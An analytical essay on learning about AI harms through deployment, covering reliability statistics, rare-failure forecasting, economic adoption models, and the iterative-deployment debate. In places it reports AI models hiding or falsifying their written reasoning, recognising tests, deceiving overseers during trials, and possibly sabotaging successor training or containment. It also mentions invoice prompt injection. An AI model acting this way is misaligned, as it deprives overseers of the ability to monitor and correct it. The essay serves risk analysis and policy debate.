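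Even a little doubt in the prior can account for most of the estimated risk. In slides for a workshop, Strigini (2025) imagines someone who is 90 per cent confident that a failure rate is 1 in 10 million but sees a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 100. The overall chance of failure is then about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the second possibility. Use without failures rightly reduces that doubt, but the last row of the table shows the limit. Being 95 per cent confident in a hundredfold extension requires a prior of about 95 per cent, so the record adds almost nothing.

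The method also requires future use to resemble past use. Bishop and colleagues warn against judging winter driving from a summer trial. Similarly, an invoice assistant that fails only at the end of the tax year would run for its ten weeks without a problem. A single mishap removes all the confidence gained from earlier use, which Bishop and colleagues think is reasonable so early in a product's life.

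### Forecasting from failures that nearly happened

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so when it gives a harmless answer, a researcher can still measure how close it came to giving a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures that a small test hasn't produced.

They choose a behaviour, such as giving instructions for a dangerous chemical, and collect perhaps 1,000 queries of the kind they expect after release. For each query they find the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. They can calculate it directly if they are looking for one specific answer, or run the query many times and count. They then convert each probability to a score

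s = −ln(−ln p)

and keep only the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect the highest scores to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. So they fit a line to the ten scores, extend it to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the result back to a probability.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p (the chance that it produces the behaviour) of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1 in 1,000. The values of −ln p are 9.2 and 6.9, so a tenfold increase in queries cuts −ln p by a quarter. Two more tenfold increases at the same rate bring it to about 3.9. The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the behaviour about 2 per cent of the time, even though the test may have produced no failures.

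Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across their main tests of the single worst query, 72 per cent were that close, but some of the rest were far off, and the average miss was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolates from all the scores. Underestimates matter most because they would lead a developer to release something it should have held back.

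The total risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. Someone who asks 100,000 slightly different questions, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one.

The largest tests covered deployments only a thousand times bigger than the evaluation, but models in public use answer billions of queries a day. The test queries and the later queries also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model.

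*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied the forecast to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low on all eleven models tested. A small test can easily miss a rare kind of prompt, and its ten highest scores then come from the wrong kind. The paper proposes training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. During training, the researchers repeatedly split the inputs into a small set and a large one, and measured how badly the small set predicted the worst scores in the large one. This made forecasts much more accurate, with little or no loss of performance. It seems less likely to help with a kind of input that is also missing from the training data.

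Other researchers have tried to measure very small probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers harmful outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. By the rule of three, plain sampling would need three billion answers without a failure to bound a probability at 1 in a billion. In importance sampling, researchers instead sample from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can collapse if the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways the original does. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the original model and shift their sampling towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. All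 these methods measure failures that researchers have already thought to look for.

### Why a new version weakens the old evidence

IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, think this is too strict, since small changes rarely make a system much worse. They argue that how much of the old record still counts depends on how confident an assessor can be that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the only change is an extra safety monitor that can stop the system, there is a strong argument that the new version will fail dangerously only where the old one did. The argument is weaker for a bug fix, because fixes sometimes add new bugs.

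Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, estimate how much safety evidence carries over when a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving. Assuming 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure provide only as much evidence as about 120 failure-free summer ones. More winter driving eventually stops helping, because it can't show whether summer is as safe. They keep the car's software the same throughout and leave software updates to future work.

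If a similar discount applied to every monthly update of a product, all the earlier months together would add only about 14 per cent to the evidence from the latest month. The discount for a new AI model could easily be larger. Retraining can change a model's behaviour anywhere, and developers have no complete list of what changed, so it is hard to argue that the new model is no worse. A more capable model also attracts new uses, so the conditions of use change along with the model.

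Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can reach very high reliability through small improvements, if each stays in use long enough to build a convincing record and the parts interact in simple ways. They doubt that complex software meets these conditions. In some large systems, each new fix eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

A defender of iterative deployment could answer that the evidence is about the developer's methods, which carry over from model to model. Littlewood and Strigini considered this argument too. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is

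(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, ten safe releases in a row leave a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh isn't safe. Even that may be optimistic, because it treats the new product as similar to the old ones. A stronger defense of incremental release is that each new model can be tested through its own staged release. But that takes time, and a developer that replaces its model every three months never has more than three months of evidence about the current one.

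### When small failures share a cause with large ones

Small failures are most informative when the same cause produces the large ones. Kalra and Paddock put the rate for human drivers at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or about 174 crashes for every death. If self-driving cars had the same ratio, 1.6 million miles without a crash would be as good evidence about their death rate as 275 million without a death. But the human ratio reflects how people crash, often because they are drunk, tired or speeding. A self-driving car might hardly ever scrape a bumper and still, very rarely, fail to detect a lorry while driving at full speed. Estimating its death rate from its scrapes would then give a figure that is far too low.

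The invoice assistant can fail in both ways. It might sometimes misread a digit in an account number, an error that has nothing to do with the size of the payment. Thousands of $20 payments therefore show how often it will misdirect a $200,000 one, and the company can work out the possible loss before it happens. But a thief might also hide instructions in an invoice to make the assistant pay the wrong person. Counting misread digits doesn't help the company predict such a theft, because the thief chooses when to strike and how much to take.

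Taleb and Douady could judge a coffee cup from its response to stress because harder blows do more damage to a cup. Littlewood and Strigini point out, however, that software usually fails because of a particular, non-obvious combination of events, and often there is no stress that can be increased gradually. A program that handles a thousand easy cases may fail on the next easy case and then handle a hard one.

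To learn from small failures, developers therefore have to record what kind each one was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can intervene when it shouldn't or fail to intervene when it should. In their example, 50,000 decisions include two failures of each kind. A log that recorded only the total would look the same if all four were missed hazards. They find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to read them cautiously. Identifying the kind of failure can take work. After a car brakes, for example, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't. The invoice company would have to record why each payment went wrong, including those that a clerk caught before any money moved.

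## Economic models of learning about harm by deploying

A trial that reveals a fault also exposes someone to it. Economists have tried to work out how much exposure the information is worth, first for land development and now for AI. Their models calculate the best speed of adoption for a given belief about how dangerous AI is. Because the modellers have to assume the level of danger, the models can't be used to estimate it. The best speed depends heavily on how people learn about harm and whether they can undo it.

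### The value of waiting

Suppose a town can build on a wild valley now or decide in ten years. Building earns $10 million in the first decade. After that, it has a 60 per cent chance of earning another $100 million and a 40 per cent chance of losing $80 million, because the valley would have been worth far more wild. The town can't undo the building. The later years are worth $28 million on average, so building now is worth $38 million, while waiting without learning anything is worth $28 million.

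Now suppose the town will know by the end of the decade which case it is in. If it waits, it will build only in the good case, so waiting is worth $60 million. The extra $32 million is the quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. The OECD credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to work Henry published the same year.

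Irreversibility alone doesn't determine whether the town should wait. If the first decade's income were $40 million, building now would be worth $68 million, and the town should go ahead. If the town could clear the site for free, building now would be worth $70 million even with the original income.

The example follows a model from Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985). They were answering critics who pointed out that people sometimes learn about a development only by starting it. They agreed that this strengthens the case for some development, but thought such cases were less common than the critics implied. An oil company has to drill to find out whether a site holds oil, but biologists can study a valley's medicinal plants without anyone building there.

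In the model, the plan's value also depends on how much of the valley the town must develop to learn the answer. If building on 5 per cent is enough, the plan is worth $58.9 million, almost as much as if the town could learn without building. If the town has to build on half, the plan is worth $49 million. Learning by use therefore justifies starting small only if a small start is enough to learn from.

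### When time alone brings the answer

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster", and some sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. For example, secondary schools might be unable to remove language models even after it became clear that they harmed learning. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, so it grows as the technology improves.

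In this model, people learn by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come, however many sectors have switched. A sector should switch once the extra output from doing so exceeds the expected loss per year,

μλη × L

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and L is the present value of the loss if it can't.

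Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. A disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average and traps half the sectors that have switched. In each sector still using the new technology, the yearly damage is one to five times what the sector produces with it. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. Their formula then gives these paths, as long as no disaster occurs:

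| Year | Chance that a disaster is still to come | Sectors switched if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Sectors switched if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage also grows faster, and because more of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

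The timelines in the table span decades largely because the model assumes a disaster would take 20 years to become apparent. If it took two years on average, the same formula would have every sector switching within 12 years at the lower growth rate. The model is therefore much better evidence for gradual adoption than for any particular timetable, and Acemoglu and Lensman say that nobody knows the right parameter values.

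They expect private firms to adopt the technology too early, because firms bear only part of any damage. One remedy they analyse is a regulatory sandbox, which lets sectors with low potential damage adopt it freely and makes other sectors wait until the risk has fallen.

### When only use brings the answer

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, uses "lab learning" to mean learning about harm without any adoption. In his own two-period model, people discover harm through use. If a share x of the economy adopts AI in the first period, they discover any existing harm with probability x.

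Let b be the benefit of full adoption in each period, d the damage if AI is harmful, μ the probability that it is, and δ the weight on the second period. If society can reverse adoption, then adopting fully and stopping if harm appears is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

This is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoff gives a plus.) With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 39 per cent. Without learning, it would be 25 per cent. When μ is between 25 and 39 per cent, society should accept an expected loss now for what it will learn.

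The same payoffs show how much the answer depends on the assumptions. The table gives the best share of the economy to adopt AI in the first period, with a lab that detects existing harm half the time:

| How people learn | Can they reverse adoption? | Best first step if the chance of harm is 20% | Best first step if it is 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| Only through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
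| Only through use | No | 69% | 45% |
| Only in the lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Only in the lab | No | 0% | 0% |

Two people who agree that the chance of harm is 27 per cent can therefore recommend anything from no adoption to full adoption. If people learn only through use and can't reverse adoption, an optimist should adopt more slowly and a pessimist more quickly.

Different harms from the same product can belong in different rows. Lab tests could measure how often the invoice assistant misreads a digit, and the company could fix that fault with an update. But Gans points out that lab tests can't show what happens once people change their behaviour in response to AI, such as when customers lay off their bookkeepers. Harm from such changes is also among the hardest to reverse, so it belongs in the third row, where the best first step is a partial one. Bengio and colleagues also reported that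 models are getting better at recognising tests, which may be making it harder to learn about harms in the lab.

The case for full adoption in the second row also depends on damage rising in proportion to use. If damage rises with the square of adoption but is the same at full adoption, the pessimist's best first step falls to about 80 per cent. The drop is no larger because the ability to stop limits the damage to one period.

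Gans has been more cautious in public than his second row in the table might suggest. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommended more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage. He also wants governments to fund alternative AI designs, because regulators can't steer people away from a harmful design if nobody has developed another. He compares this to nuclear power, where choices made for military reasons shaped later designs.

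### How many people should test it?

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote Altman's view that the only way to address AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". In their model, a developer can first release an AI system to a limited number of users, then either release it to everyone or withdraw it. A test on m users produces useful information with probability

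(m/κ)^α

where κ is the number of users at which information becomes certain and α is less than 1. If the expected harm is too great for immediate release to the whole population N, the best number of test users is

m = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ. Λ compares the future benefit per person of acting on the information with the expected net cost of adding one test user.

In a population of one million, with α = 0.5 and Λ = 0.02, the best test has 10,000 users if that many are enough to reveal the harm for certain. If certainty requires all one million, the best test has only 100 users and a 1 per cent chance of revealing anything. When the test reveals nothing, the planner keeps the product off the market. Small trials are therefore nearly useless for detecting harms that appear only at scale, but the model doesn't support a large release either.

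Developers in the model expose too many people, partly because they ignore most of the harm to others and partly because they are more optimistic than society. Making them pay for the damage works if they agree with the regulator about the risk, but an optimistic developer expects to pay very little. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators limit the number of test users, then use the results to decide whether to allow a full release. They regard Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its model Claude Mythos in April 2026, as such a test, though a voluntary one.

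Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) concluded in an earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, that regulatory approval or mandatory testing was not enough to reach the best outcome. Results this sensitive to the set-up are a weak basis for choosing an exact policy. The 2026 version also treats irreversible release crudely, by giving the second period no weight. That leaves a single choice between releasing and forbidding, and leaves out cases where an irreversible release to a few people informs the decision about everyone else, as building on 5 per cent of the valley did.

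### Shared harms and delayed ones

Acemoglu and Lensman report that their results are the same whether one disaster strikes the whole economy or each sector has its own, because they add up damage sector by sector and assume that society is neutral towards risk. If harm grows faster than the number of failures, correlation does matter. Their model then understates the danger of everyone adopting the same system, and sectors should probably switch more slowly than is optimal in the model.

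Trials are also more informative when risks are correlated across sectors. In Gans's model, AI is either harmful in every sector or harmless in every sector, so discovering harm in one protects all the others. If each sector's risk were independent, a year of safe use in accounting would provide no evidence about safety in hospitals.

In both models, an absence of bad news also counts as good news. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, examine when this is misleading. They study climate change and pandemics, where crossing an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe that arrives only after a delay. They compare this to skating on thin ice, which may crack some time before it breaks. They use the term "legacy of the past" for the probability that earlier steps have already triggered the catastrophe.

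Suppose a developer expands once a year, each expansion has a 3 per cent chance of triggering a disaster, and a disaster takes four years on average to appear. If no disaster has appeared by the tenth expansion, there is about a 12 per cent chance that one has already been triggered. Each quiet year makes it less likely that earlier expansions triggered a disaster, but each new expansion adds risk before the old risk has gone. If the developer then stops expanding, four more quiet years reduce the chance to about 5 per cent.

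The best response to this risk depends on whether cutting back would reduce the damage. Liski and Salanié find that if it would, the best policy can be to cut back for a while and later exceed the earlier level. If cutting back would help little, a higher legacy is a reason to be less cautious and enjoy the benefits while they last. Which case applies to AI may depend on whether users could return to their old methods before the failure arrived.

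### Limits on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning that comes both from use and with the passage of time. In the model, some side effects can appear only after enough people have used a technology for long enough, so neither a short, wide release nor a long, tiny trial would reveal them. The paper assumes that nobody can scale back use, and that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator but cares too little about harm or too much about gains.

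They show that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result by capping how far the technology may scale in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The firm can still go more slowly. If even a firm biased towards expansion holds back, it has probably learned something that makes waiting worthwhile for society too. A fixed waiting period between new models, which some people have proposed, would be cruder because it wouldn't respond to evidence. The adjustable cap requires a regulator who can work out the best path from its own information, which is hard to do with a new technology.

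Adoption can also be too slow. In *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025) study people who each decide when to adopt a technology and then steadily produce information for everyone else. Each person would prefer others to go first, so too few adopt early. Acemoglu and Lensman reach the opposite conclusion because adopters in their model harm other people, whereas in Laiho, Murto and Salmi's model a bad technology hurts only those who adopt it. An AI product can have too few careful early trials and too much careless use at the same time.

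*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) considers a single firm that can deploy AI now, wait, or pay a limited cost for a pilot that teaches it how to use the technology. The pilot is valuable only because it improves a later decision. The paper cites earlier work by Adner and Levinthal to caution that making decisions in sequence is not enough to create an option, because the firm also needs a limited downside and a real choice later. This is another reason for the condition that someone must act on failures. A developer that would release its next model whatever it learned from the current one exposes people to the risks of a trial without the benefit of a better release decision.

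## The dispute over whether powerful AI can be corrected after release

The maker of the invoice assistant can usually withdraw a bad update. OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether developers could still correct their mistakes if AI were much more powerful. In 2026 the dispute spread to models that companies use internally but have not released.

### Four premises behind iterative deployment

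OpenAI bases its argument on the view that AI progress is continuous. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any mental task about as well as a person, to arrive in a single leap. In that case, all developers could do was practice for it, by treating weak systems with far more caution than seemed necessary. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each system how to make the next one safe.

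Steady gains in a model's capability can produce sudden jumps in the harm it makes possible. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the attack about 1 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, the success rate is 12 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 82 per cent. People who had watched the first model fail 99 times in 100 would be badly prepared for the third, even though each model is only somewhat better than the last at any one step.

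OpenAI also argues, with good evidence, that use reveals problems that tests miss. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the first two years in which the company sold access to its language models. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but it caught hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. It had also limited the length of the model's answers because it expected propagandists to want long articles. A trial showed that the limits had little effect on rule-breaking, and the company came to suspect that short posts were the bigger risk. All these failures did little damage, and the company could see them in its own records.

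Another premise is that society needs time to adapt, and that people adapt by using AI as it improves. The evidence for this is weaker. After two years of use, OpenAI had learned a lot about spammers, but in the same 2022 post it admitted that it lacked a good understanding of its models' net effect on jobs. It also said that its internal studies of social impact had often left it with more questions than answers.

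To explain why a cautious company shouldn't wait, defenders of iterative deployment need a fourth premise, that holding back leads to a bigger jump later. OpenAI's 2025 post does not state this premise. People often call it the overhang argument, because unused potential builds up during the delay.

Suppose an AI's capability grows by one unit a month. If the developer releases a new version every three months, each release is a step of three units, but if it keeps developing and releases nothing for a year, the next step is twelve. A pause in training can have a similar effect, because researchers keep finding better methods during the pause and the next training run uses them all at once. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) cites this "algorithmic overhang" as one reason to restrict how developers use new models instead of delaying training.

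But a delay doesn't have to end in a jump. After a year without releases, the developer could first release the version it had after three months, then the later versions in order. It would be unlikely to do so if a rival had already released something better. The overhang argument therefore depends mostly on competition, and it is much weaker if all the leading developers wait together.

OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky to release to the public. It might instead test them in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only tools that the models have made. It would still have to recognise such a model before millions of people were using it.

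### The argument over GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for months. Its 2025 post attributes this caution to the old belief in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who once led the company's policy research and was first author of the 2022 post, disputes that account. Nolan reported that Brundage took part in the discussions about GPT-2. Brundage says OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment when it released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that none of this depended on expecting a leap.

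Brundage also worried that if the company decided its caution in 2019 was a mistake, people who urge caution now would look alarmist, and the company would keep releasing models unless someone produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

Critics could hardly ever meet that burden of proof for rare failures, because a dangerous model can also have a record free of serious incidents. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly weak, but this doesn't show that waiting to release it was foolish, just as the absence of a fire doesn't show that buying home insurance was foolish.

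Trager's condition that iterative deployment works best with minor changes between releases is also harder to apply than it sounds. In the 20-step attack, raising the success rate for each step from 90 to 99 per cent looks minor on a test of single steps, but makes the whole attack nearly seven times as likely to succeed. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have dealt with them.

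### When trial and error fails

Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) thinks that humanity will probably survive if this also works for AI, and concludes that people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. This advice would be sensible even if such cases were unlikely, so someone can accept it without believing that trial and error will fail.

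His simplest example is a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some faults but stop their programs from reporting the others. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers run into as many problems as before, and probably more over time. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, has the same effect on AI. People rate a model's answers, and the model learns to give answers that rate well. This removes faults the raters notice and favours any they consistently overlook.

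Something similar may already be happening with the written reasoning that models produce before they answer, which developers read to catch bad behaviour. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, according to people familiar with the companies' internal debates, the most advanced unreleased models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it. If so, a fall in visible problems could mean that developers are fixing them or that they can no longer see them.

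Trial and error also fails when nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The generator works perfectly, so he shares the plans, but someone later realises it is easy to turn into a bomb. Testing the generator would not have revealed this, because it never failed. Asking another AI for a list of dangers may not help if people can't check its answers. A medieval lord who had never seen gunpowder could not tell which of two advisers was right about a strange black powder without making some and lighting it.

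His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test would have missed the damage to people's brains, which became clear only after decades of large-scale use. This case is less bleak than the fusion generator, since governments eventually banned leaded petrol. Trial and error allowed enormous harm but worked in the end because the people harmed could still change course.

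A harder problem is that people can only correct what they can measure. Wentworth quotes Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, on the difference between persuading Bob to vote for Alice and helping Bob work out whether he should. An AI can learn persuasion by trying different messages and counting votes. It can't learn to give good advice this way, because nobody can quickly measure its quality. Christiano fears that systems that pursue easily measured goals could gradually take real influence away from people. A developer that relies on user ratings to improve its product may face a small version of this problem with every release.

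In Wentworth's other cases, the failure comes too quickly or looks too much like success. A system's abilities might jump suddenly, so the first version after the jump would have to be safe without any trials at that level. Or an AI might behave well during trials to deceive the people watching it, then behave differently once it no longer needs to.

### An attempt that has to succeed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, argues that developers must succeed on the first critical attempt. At some point, he thinks, they will run a system powerful enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. All their earlier tests will have involved systems that were too weak to do this or had no opportunity, so the first powerful system will be in a new situation. If it fails, nobody will be left to fix the next one.

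Christiano agrees that developers have to get the first critical attempt right, but he thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that nothing can be learned from earlier failures. Researchers can, for example, deliberately train small models to misbehave and check whether their detection methods work. Christiano thinks the greater difficulty is institutional, because nothing forces a developer to solve the problem before it builds the powerful system. Other researchers doubt that there will be one identifiable critical attempt.

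A calculation shows how both men could be right. Suppose ten kinds of fault could each make a powerful AI fatal, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being present. If developers learn nothing beforehand, the chance that the first powerful system has none of these faults is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. If eight of the ten appear in a milder form in weaker systems, where developers find and remove them, the chance rises to 0.8^2, or 64 per cent. The developers have then learned a great deal from earlier failures, but the first powerful system still has a more than one-in-three chance of containing a fatal fault.

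A lot therefore depends on how many fatal faults cause a milder failure first. Past releases can't settle this, because people have only seen the faults that did.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, accepts that trial and error would probably not produce a safe superintelligence but argues that nobody can be sure of this. It describes a scenario in which thousands of copies of an AI about as clever as a very bright person work together. Humans control how many copies run and how fast, read their reasoning, study their inner workings and set traps to catch bad behaviour. The AI is already roughly corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down, but it may not stay that way in unfamiliar situations. The paper considers whether a very careful team could start with this AI and work towards one that is reliably corrigible.

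The essay puts the chance of disaster at 25 per cent from a sudden jump in capability, 50 per cent from deception, and 70 per cent from confusion about what corrigibility is. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. The essay describes these rough guesses as thinking out loud. The dangers may not be independent, since a team good enough to catch deception may also be better at noticing its own confusion. If they overlapped as much as possible, the chance of avoiding all three would be 30 per cent.

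Wentworth answered that training can reward an AI only for appearing to search its own mind for faults, which may be easier than actually searching. The reply was that a student who answers algebra questions poses the same problem. The student could be cheating or relying on a few tricks, but each harder test they pass is some evidence of real understanding. Wentworth thinks people who measure an easy substitute usually misunderstand how it relates to what they care about, and would do better to ignore it. The algebra comparison is also weaker for an AI that can tell when it is being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly can.

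### How far ahead the internal models are

Customers can find faults only in the models they have. By late 2026, according to Mills's sources, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of the unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

Brinton (2026), in *If it's not safe for the public*, estimates that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index, or between 4.5 and 5.4 points depending on what the average includes. The estimate is based on a chart in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it,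 so the estimate leaves out any earlier use by a smaller group.

If the index rises by one point a month, a 5-point gap puts the public five months behind, or two and a half months if it rises by two. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A company that always releases its models three months late would therefore now leave the public about twice as far behind in capability as before.

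*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, Codex. He wrote that getting the model Astra before the public had raised productivity so much that his team moved some of its plans forward by six months. This is one manager's account of one team, but it suggests that even a short delay before release can give a developer a large advantage.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. Preparing a model for the public takes work on safeguards, interfaces and legal questions, which slows research on the next model. Releases that threaten people's jobs may also provoke governments in a way that private research does not. And a company that thinks it can reach superintelligence first has little reason to care about slightly higher sales of its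 current product.

### Making new models wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that developers must improve AI more slowly so that their work on preventing risks can keep up. He is particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a legal speed limit on this process.

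Under Amodei's proposal, which Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to the pressure to keep up with competitors. Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

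Amodei also wants mandatory testing and outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. His plan assumes that people can survive and learn from failures inside a company if progress is slow enough and someone independent is watching. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. If that claim is wrong, a waiting period only postpones the disaster.

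A waiting period may not delay powerful AI by much. Lifland's model suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, similarly estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay can be longer than the wait because each new generation has to wait in turn, but it is still short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm each other.

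Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when he wants the car to stop. Lifland would like to pause AI research and negotiate an international agreement, because he thinks learning how to build superintelligence safely will take many years.

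If waiting delays powerful AI by only a few months, most of the benefit of waiting must come from what testers can find in that time. Under Annawang's proposal, which focuses on this testing, developers would regularly save a copy of a model during training and file its hash, a short code that identifies the exact version, with an auditor. For a set period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, they could use that copy only for safety testing. The hash prevents a company from testing one version and using another. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency, such as when a developer needs a corrected model to stop a harmful one.

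The right number of days depends on how long faults take to appear. If a fault is equally likely to show up on any day of testing, the chance of finding it during the wait is:

| Average time for the fault to appear | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 75% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 30 days | 37% | 86% | 95% |
| 180 days | 7% | 28% | 39% |

Annawang expects more capable models to have more problems that are slow to appear, for example in long tasks, in models that remember earlier work, and in large groups of AI agents. The wait would then have to be longer to find the same share of faults. This plan also assumes that a few testers can produce the failures that matter, but OpenAI found that customers used GPT-3 in ways its staff had not expected.

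### Whether the public should have the model first

Patel supports the waiting period but wants the public to have access to the model during it. Under his rule, no company could use a model to build its successor until the model had been public for at least 90 days. He thinks building successors is the most dangerous use of AI, because an untrustworthy model could tamper with the next model's training data or leave gaps in the systems that contain it. A company that doesn't trust a model with the public, he argues, should trust it even less with this work. Brinton's version sets no fixed period but would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research.

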